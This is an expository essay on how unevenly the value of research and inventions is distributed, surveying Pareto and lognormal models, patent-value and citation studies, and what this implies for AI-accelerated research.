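# How unevenly research value is spread, and what that means for speeding up research with AI

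## What it means for research value to be uneven

Research results differ enormously in value. Basic work on how electrons move through semiconductors led to the transistor, which modern communication depends on, while many sound papers from the same years mattered only to a few specialists. Economists, and the scientometricians who study science through its publications and citations, have been measuring this spread for decades. Now that AI systems do parts of research, the spread affects how much faster valuable knowledge would arrive if AI made some research ten times faster.

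Faster research can add hardly any value, and how much it adds depends heavily on which problems are sped up. A tenfold speed-up on questions whose answers few people need adds little unless there are a great many such questions. A tenfold speed-up on an important problem can disappoint too. A chemist who finds a candidate molecule in one day instead of ten, and then waits six months for the animal study, has the result only nine days sooner. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) modelled how far AI can accelerate different fields, from cancer therapeutics to software design. In the model, the outcome depends on the share of research tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. How much the finished results are worth is a separate question, which requires a definition of worth.

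### Value, profit and attention

The research value of a result is what it is worth to its users or to society. Economists usually call this social value and distinguish it from private value, the profit that the innovator captures. The two can differ greatly. Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, list the people who gain without paying the inventor: users, imitators, and later innovators who build on the idea. Calculus is an extreme case, because people have used it since the seventeenth century and its inventors collected no royalties.

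Private value can also exceed social value. Bryan and Williams (2021), in *Innovation*, give the example of a new heart drug that is only slightly better than existing drugs. It may capture nearly the whole market, so its maker earns a great deal, mostly at the expense of the older drugs' makers, while patients gain a little. Firms racing to develop the same product waste effort in a similar way, since each ignores how it reduces the others' chances of success.

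On average the gap favours society. Bryan and Williams cite estimates that put the social returns to research and development (R&D) at no less than double the private ones. Jones and Summers reach a striking figure by a very simple route. They take the growth that a year of R&D buys, value it over all future years, and divide by what the year's R&D cost:

benefit per dollar = (g / r) / (x / y)

Here g is the growth rate of income per person, r the discount rate, and x / y the share of national income spent on R&D. For the United States g is about 1.8% and x / y about 2.7%, so at a discount rate of 5% a dollar of R&D returns about $13. This assumes that all growth comes from formal R&D, which inflates the estimate. Jones and Summers later relax this assumption and several others, and some of those changes raise the estimate again. But the $13 is an average over all projects, including failures,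 so it would be the same whether the return came from a thousand modest improvements or from one invention and 999 failures.

Scientific attention is a third quantity, which people often use as a stand-in for value because citations are easy to count. Gans points out in *Simplified Quest for Knowledge* that recognition in science typically depends more on how other researchers use a piece of work than on its direct contribution to knowledge. Attention also attracts more attention. In *How much do people differ in productivity* (2021), the careers organisation 80,000 Hours notes that citations could be very unequal even if scientific ability were not, for instance if everyone cites the paper that already has the most citations.

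### Two shapes for an uneven spread

Adult heights cluster around a typical value, and no adult is ten times as tall as another. The value of research has no such limit, partly because an idea takes the same work to create whether one person uses it or a million do. In a heavy-tailed distribution, very large values are common enough to make up much of the total. The two most common such distributions in the literature on research are the Pareto and the lognormal.

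In a Pareto distribution, the chance that a result is worth more than x is (x / m)^(−α), where m is the smallest possible value and α is the tail index. If α = 3, about one in 1,000 results, each worth at least 1 unit, will be worth more than 10, and there is only a one-in-a-thousand chance that any will be worth more than 100. If α = 1.5, about 32 will be worth more than 10 and about one more than 100. A lower α therefore means that value is more concentrated. Real data seldom fit this formula at small values, so statisticians often speak of a Pareto tail. The textbook *Economic Networks* (2022) defines it as a distribution for which t^α times the chance of exceeding t approaches a positive constant as t grows, which places no restriction on how small values are distributed.

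The same inequality recurs at every level of a Pareto distribution. In an example from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *The Pareto distribution and r > g*, the top 1% of households own 40% of all wealth, and the top 1% of those households own 40% of that, or 16% of the whole. Charles Jones's *Pareto and Piketty* (2014) shows that exponential growth for an exponentially distributed length of time yields a Pareto distribution. Jones was writing about incomes, but the same reasoning applies to research methods. Suppose the use of each new method grows 10% a year until something better displaces it, and the chance of displacement is a constant 15% a year. Then α is the displacement rate divided by the growth rate, or 1.5, and the most widely used methods are the ones that went longest without being displaced.

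A quantity has a lognormal distribution if its logarithm follows a bell curve. Such distributions arise when many independent factors multiply together. Zener (1968) recounts that the physicist William Shockley explained scientists' output this way. Shockley argued that publishing takes several distinct abilities, from picking a good problem to persisting with a journal, and that these abilities multiply. His list had eight items, and someone 50% better at each would be about 26 times as productive.

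The value of results could work similarly. Suppose ten factors, such as how many people have the problem, whether the method transfers to other cases, and whether anyone adopts it, each either double or halve a result's value. Among 1,024 results, one for every combination, the 252 in the middle are worth 1 unit each. Although no single factor is extreme, the best result is worth 1,024 units, or 11% of the total, and the best eleven, about 1% of the results, make up 38%.

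A Pareto distribution with α of about 1.28 would give the top 1% nearly the same share as in the lognormal example. But it would give the top thousandth 22% of the value, twice what it holds in the lognormal example. *Gibrat's law for cities* (2009) explains that the lognormal behaves like a Pareto whose tail index rises slowly with value. Its tail therefore eventually falls off faster than any Pareto's.

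Pareto and lognormal distributions are quite distinct given enough data from the far tail, but researchers rarely have enough. One standard diagnostic plots the average excess above a threshold as the threshold rises. According to *Are your data really Pareto distributed?* (2013), this plot needs more than 10,000 observations on average to clearly separate the two. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, warn that fitting a straight line by least squares, a common shortcut, can give substantially wrong estimates of α and no indication of whether the data follow a Pareto law at all. A published tail index therefore deserves some suspicion until one knows how it was estimated.

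### How much of the value the top holds

The top share is the fraction of total value that the most valuable 1% or 10% of results hold. For a Pareto distribution with α above 1 it follows from α alone:

share of the top fraction p = p^(1 − 1/α)

To derive the formula, we first find the lowest value a result can have and still be in the top fraction p. We set the chance of exceeding x equal to p and solve for x, which gives m × p^(−1/α). In a Pareto distribution, the average value above any cut-off is α / (α − 1) times that cut-off. All results are worth at least m, so their average is m × α / (α − 1), and the average within the top group is p^(−1/α) times as large. The top group makes up a fraction p of all results, so its share of the total value is p × p^(−1/α), or p^(1 − 1/α).

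For the top 10%, α = 3 gives 0.1^(2/3), or about 22% of the value, and α = 1.5 gives 0.1^(1/3), or about 46%.

| Tail index α | Top 10% hold | Top 1% hold | Bottom half hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22% | 5% | 37% |
| 2 | 32% | 10% | 29% |
| 1.5 | 46% | 22% | 21% |
| 1.1 | 81% | 66% | 6% |

Near the bottom of the table, small differences in α have a large effect on the shares. A fall from 1.5 to 1.1 triples the share of the top 1%. The formula assumes that every result follows the Pareto law. If only the best fifth of a field's results follow it, the formula gives shares of the value within that fifth.

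When α is 1 or less, the formula does not apply because the distribution has no finite mean. At α = 1, results worth ten times as much are ten times rarer, so the band of results worth 1 to 10 units contributes as much in total as the band from 10 to 100, or from 100 to 1,000. A larger sample reaches higher bands, each of which adds as much as the last, so the average keeps rising. When α is below 1, higher bands contribute more than lower ones. At α = 0.7, each band contributes about twice as much as the one below it.

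One can still compute an average from any finite sample, but Newman explains in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* that it is a poor guide to the average of the next sample, since a single huge value can change it drastically. Newman also shows that the largest value in a sample of n grows roughly as n^(1/α). At α = 0.7, collecting ten times as many results would typically make the best one about 27 times as large, and in a big enough sample nearly all the value is in the top 1%, or in any other fixed top fraction. Real research values must have some ceiling, so an infinite mean is a mathematical idealisation, but averages are still unstable below that ceiling.

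Direct records of research returns are poor, so to estimate where research falls on this scale, Sornette and Zajdenweber used film revenues in *Economic returns of research*. Films, like research projects, need talent, money and luck, and trade papers publish what they earn. In 1993 *Jurassic Park* took more than $868 million worldwide, the runner-up $349 million and the hundredth film about $23 million. The tail index was about 1.3 for that year and about 1.5 for 1977 to 1994. If research were similar, Sornette and Zajdenweber argue, a few unpredictable discoveries could supply a large part of its return, and any audit covering only a few years would be close to worthless. This conclusion depends heavily on the comparison with films, but nobody builds a later film out of *Jurassic Park* the way engineers built computers out of transistors. Patent data are more closely related to research,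 and Silverberg and Verspagen (2004) used them in *The size distribution of innovations revisited* to estimate a tail index of about 0.7 for financial returns and 3 to 5 for citations.

### The long tail and the reach of a method

"Long tail" has two nearly opposite meanings. Statisticians often use it for the far right of a distribution, where the few huge values are. In retailing, it came to mean the thousands of obscure titles that each sell a handful of copies. From here on, "long tail" means the many small or obscure problems, and "top of the distribution" means the few very valuable ones. A field can have a lot of value in both. At α = 1.5, for example, the top 10% of results hold 46% of the value and the other 90% hold 54%.

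A research tool seldom helps with all of these problems. Its reach is the set of problems or tasks that it can speed up, whether by a little or a lot. Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, use the OncoMouse, a mouse genetically engineered for research, as an example of narrow reach. It changed how biomedical scientists work but has no obvious use in aerospace, energy or information technology. Their example of wide reach is deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on data, because classification and prediction are bottlenecks in so many fields.

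A tool can also extend what researchers attempt. Optical lenses improved spectacles, but in microscopes and telescopes they let people study things that nobody could have studied before, which "ten times faster" describes poorly. Cockburn and colleagues borrow a phrase from the economist Zvi Griliches, who called the technique behind hybrid corn "the invention of a method of inventing" because breeders could use it to make a new variety for each locality. In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) write that some innovations raise productivity growth only until everyone has adopted them, but that inventions in the method of invention have long-lasting effects, as do general purpose technologies, which spread widely, keep improving and prompt further inventions.

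AI tools can be useful for only some parts of a project, just as they can be useful in only some fields. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) contrasts strong design aids, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with subtler tools that help scientists generate questions. A biologist with AlphaFold gets a protein's structure quickly but may still spend years finding out what the protein does.

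Suppose a tool reaches one problem in ten in a field where α is 1.5. It reaches 46% of the field's value if those problems are the most valuable tenth, but only about 3% if they are the least valuable. A count of problems would be the same in both cases. There is also little reason to expect the tool to reach problems at random. In the model in *A Quest for Knowledge* (Carnehl and Schneider, 2025), a question's novelty determines both how valuable its answer is and how hard it is to find. A tool that does best on questions close to what people already know will therefore reach problems in a particular range of value. That range need not be the lowest, because in the model the benefit of a discovery rises with novelty only up to a point and then falls.

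## Measuring the value of inventions with patents and profits

Owners rarely sell patents on an open market, so economists seldom see a price for an invention. Instead, they estimate its value from the fees that owners pay to keep a patent, the price at which owners say they would sell, the royalties and profits that inventions bring in, or the share prices of the firms that hold them. All of these measure private value. The top 10% of inventions hold about half of the total value or more by nearly all of these measures, but the estimates range from 47% to 93%, partly because the methods treat the most valuable inventions so differently.

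### Renewal fees

In many countries a patent's owner must pay a fee every year, and a missed payment cancels the patent for good. An owner who pays presumably thinks the patent is worth the money. *Patents as Options* (Pakes, 1986) used renewal fees and counts of patents renewed at each age, covering about 2.5 million patents in France, Britain and Germany.

The obvious approach is to assume that an owner renews whenever the patent earns more than the fee that year. But owners often apply before they know what an invention is good for, and early fees are low, so many pay simply to keep their chances open. Pakes therefore treated each renewal as buying an option. At age a the patent is worth

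V(a) = max{0, r(a) + β × E[V(a + 1)] − c(a)}

where r(a) is what the owner gains this year from holding the patent, c(a) is the fee, E[V(a + 1)] is the patent's expected value next year, and β is a discount factor, which Pakes set at 0.9. An owner who gains $20 this year will still pay a $50 fee if the discounted future value is more than $30. Pakes then looked for the spread of returns at which simulated owners would drop their patents at the same ages as real ones.

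The average French patent was worth an estimated $5,631 and the median $534. The most valuable 10% of patents held 68.7% of the total value in France, 55.7% in Britain and 47.3% in Germany, while the least valuable half held 1.8%, 3.2% and 7.3%. The countries are not quite comparable, because the French figures cover all applications and the German figures cover only patents granted by a rather strict office. Pakes gave the British estimates little weight because the British data miss the first few years, when owners learn most. In the French estimates, 18% of owners found a more profitable use for their invention in the first year, and owners learned essentially nothing more after the fifth year.

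Renewals contain very little information about the top of the distribution. An owner who gains $5,000 a year from a patent and one who gains $5 million will both renew until it expires, so the data can't distinguish them. Above the highest fee, the estimates depend on the curves that the economist assumes. Pakes assumed that returns start out lognormal and that later discoveries follow an exponential distribution, neither of which has a Pareto tail. As a result, the estimates give the top 1% of French patents only 16% of the value, whereas a Pareto distribution with the same share for the top 10% would give them 47%. Pakes warned that many other models might fit the renewals equally well but have substantially different implications.

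Later renewal studies have found similar or greater concentration. *Apportioning Value In Patent Portfolio License And Sale Agreements* (Vigil and Zhang, 2022) collects several of them for use in patent lawsuits. One followed some 70,000 US patents issued in 1986 and found that the top 10% held 70% of the value. Another covered French patents from 1969 to 1982. Vigil and Zhang used its published percentiles to calculate that the top 10% held 55% of the value in pharmaceuticals and 80 to 86% in electronics, although they too had to assume a lognormal curve.

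A renewal fee also buys only legal protection, and Pakes and Simpson (1989) separate the value of that protection from the value of the patented idea. For example, a firm whose process is hard to copy loses little when the patent lapses, even if the process is very valuable. Pakes estimated that the annual returns from holding patents were about 13% of what businesses in the three countries spent on R&D, and noted that these returns might be only a small fraction of what the ideas earned.

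### Sale prices, royalties and profits

One way to get closer to an invention's value is to ask its owner for a price. Harhoff, Scherer and Vopel (1997), in *Exploring the Tail of Patented Invention Value Distributions*, did this for German patents that West German and US owners had applied for in 1977 and kept in force for the full term. According to Vigil and Zhang, owners were asked for the smallest amount they would have accepted for the patent, had they known from the start how profitable it would be. A seller gives up the invention itself along with the right to exclude others, so this price should be closer to the invention's value than a renewal fee is.

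Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies (2000) found in *Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation* that the top 10% of 772 German inventions held 88% of the total value. One patent was worth about a billion marks. Owners first placed each German patent in one of five bands, from under DM 40,000 to over DM 5 million, and the researchers then interviewed many of the owners with the most valuable patents. Among 222 American inventions, the top 10% held 81 to 85% of the value, depending on whether the researchers guessed that patents in the highest American band averaged $200 million or $250 million.

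These answers describe a hypothetical sale and rely on memories up to two decades old. The sample also leaves out all patents that their owners had let lapse. *Citation Frequency and the Value of Patented Innovation* confirms, using similar surveys, that such patents were worth significantly less, so including them would give the top 10% of all patents an even larger share of the total value.

Records of the money that inventors and investors actually received are better evidence, though they exist only for some inventions. In *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, Scherer and Harhoff (2000) analyzed the two patent surveys alongside six other datasets and found that the top 10% took between 48% and 93% of the returns. The table below gives Scherer and colleagues' figures for the same eight datasets. The last column is a tail index for roughly the top quarter of each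 sample.

| Dataset | Measure of value | Cases | Top 10% hold | Tail index α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German inventions | Owner's sale price | 772 | 88% | 0.87 |
| US inventions | Owner's sale price | 222 | 81–85% | 0.43 |
| Harvard licences | Royalties, 1977–95 | 118 | 84% | 0.71 |
| Six US universities | Royalties in a single year | 350–466 | 91.5–93% | 0.61–0.65 |
| Start-ups, first sample | Investors' gains | 383 | 62% | 0.97 |
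| Start-ups, second sample | Investors' gains | 670 | 59% | 0.90 |
| Newly listed technology firms | Share value in 1995 | 110 | 62% | 0.82 |
| New drugs, 1970s | Estimated profits | 98 | 55% | 1.22 |
| New drugs, 1980–84 | Estimated profits | 66 | 48% | 1.36 |

Value is most concentrated among patents and least among drugs. Scherer and colleagues suggest that this is partly because several patents often protect a single drug, so counting by drug combines valuable patents with nearly worthless ones. The drug figures may also understate concentration, because they apply the same profit margin to every drug, and best-sellers probably have higher margins. The tail indices are only a rough guide, because Scherer and colleagues fitted them by least squares, an unreliable shortcut.

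### Share prices

A third method uses investors' judgement instead of the owner's. Kogan and co-authors (2017), whose work Vigil and Zhang describe, studied US patents granted to listed companies between 1926 and 2010. They measured the change in each company's share price over the three days from the grant, subtracted the movement of the whole market, estimated how much of the remainder was due to the patent, and multiplied that by the company's market value. If a grant raises the share price of a $10 billion company by 0.1%, the patent's estimated value is $10 million.

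The difficult step is estimating how much of the change in share price the patent caused. A $10 billion company can easily gain or lose 1% of its value in three days for unrelated reasons. That is $100 million, ten times the value of the patent in this example. The method also leaves out universities, private firms and individual inventors, since they have no share price.

Vigil and Zhang used an updated version of the data, with 2.8 million patents granted up to 2019, to calculate that the top 10% of patents hold 52% of the value in mechanical engineering, 57% in pharmaceuticals and 60% in both chemicals and electronics. These shares are well below those from the German survey. This would be expected even if both methods worked perfectly, because share prices reflect how uneven inventions look in advance, while surveys and royalties reflect how uneven they turn out to be. If ten patents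 looked equally promising on the day of the grant, and one would go on to earn $100 million and the others nothing, investors would value each at $10 million. Asked 20 years later, the owners would report that one patent had earned $100 million and the other nine nothing.

### Why large portfolios stay risky

Scherer and Harhoff conclude that even when a government or company funds many projects, the successes and failures often do not average out, and the total return remains very uncertain. A funder needs a sizeable number of projects to be reasonably confident of a notable success, and should not count a programme as a failure just because most of its projects lost money.

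Averaging over many projects smooths out returns when no single project can change the total much. If returns follow a bell curve, making a portfolio 100 times as large cuts the fluctuations in its average return by a factor of ten. If returns have a Pareto tail with α between 1 and 2, the fluctuations shrink more slowly, in proportion to n^(1/α − 1) for n projects. At α = 1.3, close to the figures for drugs, the same increase in size cuts them only by a factor of about three. When α is below 1, as in every row of the table except the drugs, returns have no finite mean, so the average doesn't stabilize as the portfolio grows.

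A lognormal distribution does have a finite mean, but averages over many patents can still vary widely. The lognormal curve that Vigil and Zhang fitted to one group of French electronics patents has a standard deviation about 9.5 times its mean. The average value of 100 independent patents drawn from this curve would have a standard deviation of 95% of the mean, and the average of 1,000 would still have one of 30%. The conclusion about portfolios therefore holds whichever curve is right.

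The newly listed firms in the table show how much one company can affect the total. Scherer and colleagues calculated that an investor who put $1,000 into each of 110 technology companies that went public between 1983 and 1986 would have had $534,580 in 1995, about 7% more than if the same money had gone into the NASDAQ index. They then noticed that their search had missed Microsoft. Another $1,000 invested there would have grown to $129,958, and the portfolio of 111 companies would have beaten the index by 31%.

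### Lognormal or Pareto at the top

Harhoff and colleagues tested lognormal, Pareto and the more flexible Singh-Maddala distributions on the full-term German patents, and the lognormal fitted best. Scherer (1996), in *The Size Distribution of Profits from Innovation*, had also found that university royalties, drug profits and returns on start-ups were closer to lognormal than to Pareto. A Pareto distribution gives a straight line when the number of inventions above each value is plotted with logarithmic scales on both axes, but these data bend downwards.

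A later European survey also fits a lognormal well. *The Value of European Patents* reports a mean value of more than €3 million, a median of about a tenth of that, and a most common value of a few thousand euros. A lognormal with a mean of €3 million and a median of €300,000 peaks at about €3,000, close to the survey's most common value. Under that lognormal, the top 10% of patents would hold about 80% of the total value.

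Silverberg and Verspagen argue that although the distributions look lognormal overall, the top is different. In their view, a curve can fit thousands of ordinary inventions very well and still be badly wrong about the few largest. They therefore used extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Many heavy-tailed distributions have a roughly Pareto tail, so one can estimate α using only the values above a high enough cut-off.

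The usual tool for this is the Hill estimator, which *Where does the tail begin* gives in this form:

1/α ≈ (1/k) × Σ ln(X(i) / X(k+1))

Here X(1) is the largest value, X(2) the next largest and so on, and the sum runs over the top k values. To estimate α, one divides each top value by the cut-off, takes the logarithms of these ratios, averages them, and inverts the average. Suppose the cut-off is $10 million and four inventions exceed it, at $12 million, $20 million, $40 million and $150 million. The average logarithm is 1.24, so α is about 0.8. Without the largest invention, α would be about 1.3.

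The estimate depends heavily on a few cases if k is small, and includes ordinary inventions that do not belong to the tail if k is large. Silverberg and Verspagen used a statistical rule to choose the cut-off for each dataset. Their data included European and US patent citations, citations to patents on CT scanners, and Harvard's licence revenues. For Dutch and British surveys, in which owners had given ranges of value, they used a different method suited to grouped data.

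The tail index (α) of about 0.7 for financial returns comes from the 2004 version of Silverberg and Verspagen's study. The published 2007 version gives 0.6 to 1 for financial returns and 3 to 5 for citations. If α is 0.7, one in five inventions above any high cut-off is worth more than ten times the cut-off. That share falls to one in 1,000 if α is 3, and to one in 100,000 if α is 5.

The top-share formula implies that the top 10% of the tail holds between 16% and 22% of the tail's citations. The formula doesn't work for returns, because α is below 1 and the top share depends on the number of inventions in the sample. In a sample of 118 from a pure Pareto distribution with α = 0.7, the top 10% would typically hold a little over 80% of returns, close to the share in Harvard's 118 licences. In a sample of 10,000, they would hold about 97%.

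However, a tail can have an estimated index below 1 without being Pareto. For the lognormal curve for French electronics patents, the Hill estimator would give an α of about 0.8 for the top quarter and about 1.4 for the top hundredth. On a Pareto curve, α would stay constant as the cut-off rises, but there are too few Harvard licences to check this, because the top hundredth is a single licence.

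The downward bend is inconclusive too. Scherer and colleagues simulated patents from a pure Pareto distribution with α = 0.5 and got a clear bend when they let neighbouring patents raise or lower each other's value, as complementary and competing technologies do. On balance, the lognormal seems to describe most inventions better, but the existing samples are too small to establish the distribution's shape among the most valuable 1%. That uncertainty matters most for estimating how valuable the next record-breaking invention could be.

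The gap between returns and citations is much better established, and it makes patent citations a poor measure of concentration. Even if citations ranked patents in exact order of value, indices of 0.7 for returns and 3 for citations would imply that a patent with twice as many citations was worth about 20 times as much. The actual ranking is loose. *Citation Frequency and the Value of Patented Innovation*, a survey of 962 inventions, found that more valuable patents receive more citations from later patents. But in *The Value of European Patents*, citations combined with three other indicators (references, claims and the number of countries in which the owner applied) explained only 2.7% of the variance.

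### What patents and profits leave out

None of these methods includes spillovers, the benefits that go to people other than the owner. We cannot infer from estimates of the average gap between social and private returns whether social value is more or less concentrated than profit. If every invention were worth twice as much to society as to its owner, the top 10% of inventions would account for the same share of social value as of profit. But if the most useful inventions are also the ones others build on most, social value is more concentrated than profit.

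Some of the largest spillovers come from work that earns its authors nothing. *Standing on the shoulders of science* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2019) found that US patents building directly on scientific research are worth $2.9 million more on average than other patents in the same technology. Any part of that difference due to the science is counted as the value of someone else's patent.

Patent data also omit inventions that were never patented, which may include some of the best. *The role of patents and secrecy for intellectual property protection* (2023) models how firms choose between patenting an invention and keeping it secret. In the model, when patent rights are weak, firms patent only medium-sized inventions. They don't patent small ones because of the cost, and they keep large ones secret because a patent would disclose them to imitators. If firms behave this way, patent data understate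 how uneven inventions are, because they omit both the smallest and the largest. Theorems cannot be patented, so these methods cannot be used for pure mathematics.

The value of an invention can also differ greatly from the value of the problem it solves. Suppose a crop disease costs farmers $1 billion a year and two firms patent equally good cures in the same month. Competition may push the price down so far that neither patent is worth much, even though curing the disease is worth $1 billion a year to farmers. A third cure would add almost no value, even if it were just as ingenious.

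There is some evidence that problems themselves differ greatly in value. Scherer and colleagues re-examined the economist Edwin Mansfield's data on R&D projects at 16 companies. A project had a 57% chance of technical success, a technically successful project had a 65% chance of reaching the market, and a marketed product had a 74% chance of earning an adequate return, for an overall success rate of 27%. Scherer and colleagues simulated 156 firms with chances of success that varied around these averages but with the same potential profit. The top 10% of firms took only 24% of the profits, half the lowest share in any of the real datasets. Differences in the odds of success were far from enough to explain the real spread, and their fuller simulations suggested that the potential profits were very uneven to begin with.

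Mansfield's figures also imply that better research alone could have raised these companies' overall success rate from 27% to at most 48%. That would have been the rate if every project had met its technical goals and the other two probabilities had stayed the same.

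## Measuring the value of papers with citations and researchers' choices

Basic science seldom leads to patents or royalties, so people usually judge its results by citations, the references that later papers make to earlier ones. The number a paper receives depends on its field, its journal and its early luck as well as its merits. Scientometricians can largely correct for field, but the effects of journal and early luck are harder to remove.

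### Comparing citations across fields

Among articles published in 1999, those with 100 citations were about 50 times as common in developmental biology as in aerospace engineering. Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano (2008), in *Universality of citation distributions*, removed such differences by dividing an article's citations, c, by the average for its field and year, c₀:

relative citations = c / c₀

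Aerospace articles averaged 5.65 citations, so one with 20 citations scores about 3.5. Developmental biology articles averaged 38.67, so one with 100 citations scores only about 2.6.

After this division, the distributions for 14 fields, from mathematics to tropical medicine, nearly matched a single lognormal curve. Radicchi and colleagues also ranked the articles from all fields together. When they ranked by raw citations, the share of a field's articles in the overall top 20% varied widely between fields, with a standard deviation of 12.4 percentage points. When they ranked by relative citations, the standard deviation was 1.15 points, barely above the 1.09 expected from chance alone.

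On the shared curve, the top 10% of articles receive about 44% of the citations and the top 1% about 12%. Citations are thus less concentrated than the value of inventions by any measure in the previous section, which fits with the high tail index of patent citations.

The rescaling sets the average of every field to 1, so a field whose results save many lives looks no more valuable than one whose results interest a few specialists. Radicchi and colleagues warn that an outstanding score in a very narrow specialty may mean less for science or society than a lower score in a field with wide implications.

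Later tests found more exceptions to the shared curve. *Universality of citation distributions revisited* (Waltman, van Eck and van Raan, 2011) covered 184 fields, including the social sciences. If one curve fitted all of them, about 10% of each field's papers would be in the overall top 10%. In 55 fields the share was below 9% or above 11%, whereas chance would produce about 13 such fields. The shares ranged from 7% in crystallography to 14% in the materials science of paper and wood.

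Most of the fields with too many top papers had few citations overall. In petroleum engineering, for example, about two-thirds of papers had no citations after ten years. Radicchi and colleagues had left out uncited papers. When Waltman and colleagues did the same, only 23 of 176 fields fell outside the band, where about 14 were expected to. The remaining differences may be real, with impact more uneven in some fields than in others.

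The fit also depends on how long after publication one counts citations. *Universality of citation distributions and its explanation* (Golosovsky, 2020) followed physics, mathematics and economics papers from 1984 and found that the rescaled curves coincided in the early years but separated later. In Golosovsky's model, early citations mostly reflect a paper's appeal to readers, which has a similar spread in all three disciplines. Later citations come increasingly from people who found the paper in another paper's reference list, and that process differs between disciplines.

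### How cited papers attract more citations

No scientist can read all of the million or so papers that appear each year. Many scientists therefore find papers to read in the reference lists of other papers. A highly cited paper appears in more of these lists, so more scientists find it and some cite it, which adds it to still more lists. This process is called cumulative advantage, or the Matthew effect.

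*The Science of Science* (Wang and Barabási, 2021) describes a model of how papers gain citations that Derek de Solla Price proposed in 1976. New papers keep arriving, and each cites existing papers with a probability proportional to the citations they already have. The model produces a distribution of citations with a Pareto tail even if all papers are equally good.

The effect can be strong even when two papers are equally good. Suppose each has one citation, and every later author cites one of the two, choosing each with a probability proportional to its current count. If the first author picks paper A, then A leads by two to one, and the next author picks it with a probability of two-thirds. After many choices, every final split is equally likely, so in one case out of five, one paper ends up with at least nine times as many citations as the other. If authors tossed a coin instead, 100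 citations would split more unevenly than 65 to 35 less than once in a hundred trials.

Price's model also implies that early papers keep their lead. In network science, which began as a field in the late 1990s, the first 10% of papers received 101 citations on average, while the next 10%, published immediately afterwards, received 26.

Yet later papers sometimes overtake all the earlier ones, as the paper on Bardeen-Cooper-Schrieffer theory did in superconductivity. Wang and Barabási therefore favour a model in which papers also differ in "fitness", their inherent ability to attract citations. In this model, citations would follow a Pareto distribution if all papers had the same fitness, and a lognormal distribution if fitness followed a bell curve. Several studies have found a lognormal distribution. So papers probably differ in fitness, but citation counts exaggerate the differences. In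 the time one paper's citations grow tenfold, those of a paper with twice the fitness grow a hundredfold. Fitness also isn't the same as value, because it depends partly on the journal and the size of the audience.

*The impact factor's Matthew effect* (Larivière and Gingras, 2009) isolated the journal's influence on citations by comparing 4,532 pairs of apparently identical papers. Each pair had the same title, first author and number of references, but appeared in two journals with different impact factors (roughly, a journal's recent citations per paper). The copy in the higher-impact journal received 11.9 citations on average, compared with 6.33 for the other copy. Mathematics papers showed no such gap, but the sample had only 74 pairs of them.

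A twofold difference is large for papers with identical contents, but it is much smaller than the whole spread in citations. On Radicchi and colleagues' curve, a paper at the 90th percentile has about 19 times as many citations as one at the 10th. The journal alone can't explain a spread that wide, although other kinds of early luck may also contribute.

Scientists' opinions suggest that citations rank papers reasonably well. Wang and Barabási describe a survey of the 400 most-cited biomedical scientists, the vast majority of whom considered their most-cited paper their most important. In another study, close to 2,000 authors chose which of two papers was more relevant to their research. They systematically picked the better-cited paper when both were their own, but when only one was, they overwhelmingly picked it, even against some of the most-cited papers in the field. Neither result shows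 that a paper with ten times the citations is worth ten times as much.

### Large fields and a fixed canon

If attention is limited, publishing more papers may not bring more new ideas into use. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) studied 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They found that as a field publishes more papers per year, a larger share of citations goes to papers that are already famous.

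When electrical and electronic engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the top 1% of papers collected 8.6% of the field's citations. At 100,000 papers a year, they collected 16.7%, and the least-cited half's share had fallen from 43.7% to a little over 20%. The ranking of the most-cited papers also changes less in large fields. Chu and Evans compared the ranking of each field's 50 most-cited papers from one year to the next. The estimated correlation was 0.25 for fields with 1,000 new papers a year and 0.74 for those with 100,000. In the largest fields, the yearly citation counts of the most-cited papers held steady on average, while those of papers just outside the top 1% fell by about 17% a year.

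Chu and Evans propose two mechanisms. Overloaded readers and reviewers make sense of new work by relating it to papers they already know, so authors cite those papers to show where their own work belongs. New ideas also compete for attention, and when too many arrive at once, none may hold it long enough to spread. In small fields, papers that reached the top 0.1% typically took about nine years to get there. In the largest fields, the few that reached it took less than a year, too fast to have spread gradually from reader to reader.

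These are correlations, and the age of a field could explain some of them. A young field might try many directions, settle on a fruitful canon, and then grow because of it. Chu and Evans describe this possibility in their *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* and could not rule it out, although field size still had a significant effect after they controlled for the passage of time.

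If field size is the cause, citations will become a worse measure of value as AI helps people write more papers. The most-cited papers would get a larger share of citations even if the new papers were as valuable as the old ones, both on average and at the top.

### Unusual combinations and displaced ideas

Two other measures use the pattern of citations instead of their number. Atypicality measures how unusual a paper's combination of sources is. For each pair of journals in the reference list, one counts how often papers cite the two together and compares this with what would happen if references were shuffled at random:

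z = (observed − expected) / standard deviation

Sociology papers often cite the *American Sociological Review* alongside the *American Journal of Sociology*, so that pair has a high z. Pairing either journal with *Physical Review Letters*, a physics journal, gives a low z. A paper's atypicality is the 10th percentile of its z values with the sign reversed, so a higher score means more unusual combinations.

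The disruption index, D, measures whether later authors cite a paper in place of the work it built on. It sorts later papers into those that cite only the paper itself (a), those that cite both the paper and its references (b), and those that cite only the references (c):

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

If 60 later papers cite only the new paper, 20 cite both it and its references, and 120 cite only the references, the index D is (60 − 20)/200, or 0.2. D runs from −1 to 1, and a paper above 0 is called displacing.

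*Displacing Science* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2024) calculated both measures for 41 million journal articles. Between 1965 and 2020, the share of papers with atypicality above 0 rose from 40% to 55%, while the share of displacing papers fell from 50% to 20%. The number of highly displacing papers, with D above 0.3, stayed about the same, even though scientists published far more papers in 2020 than in 1965.

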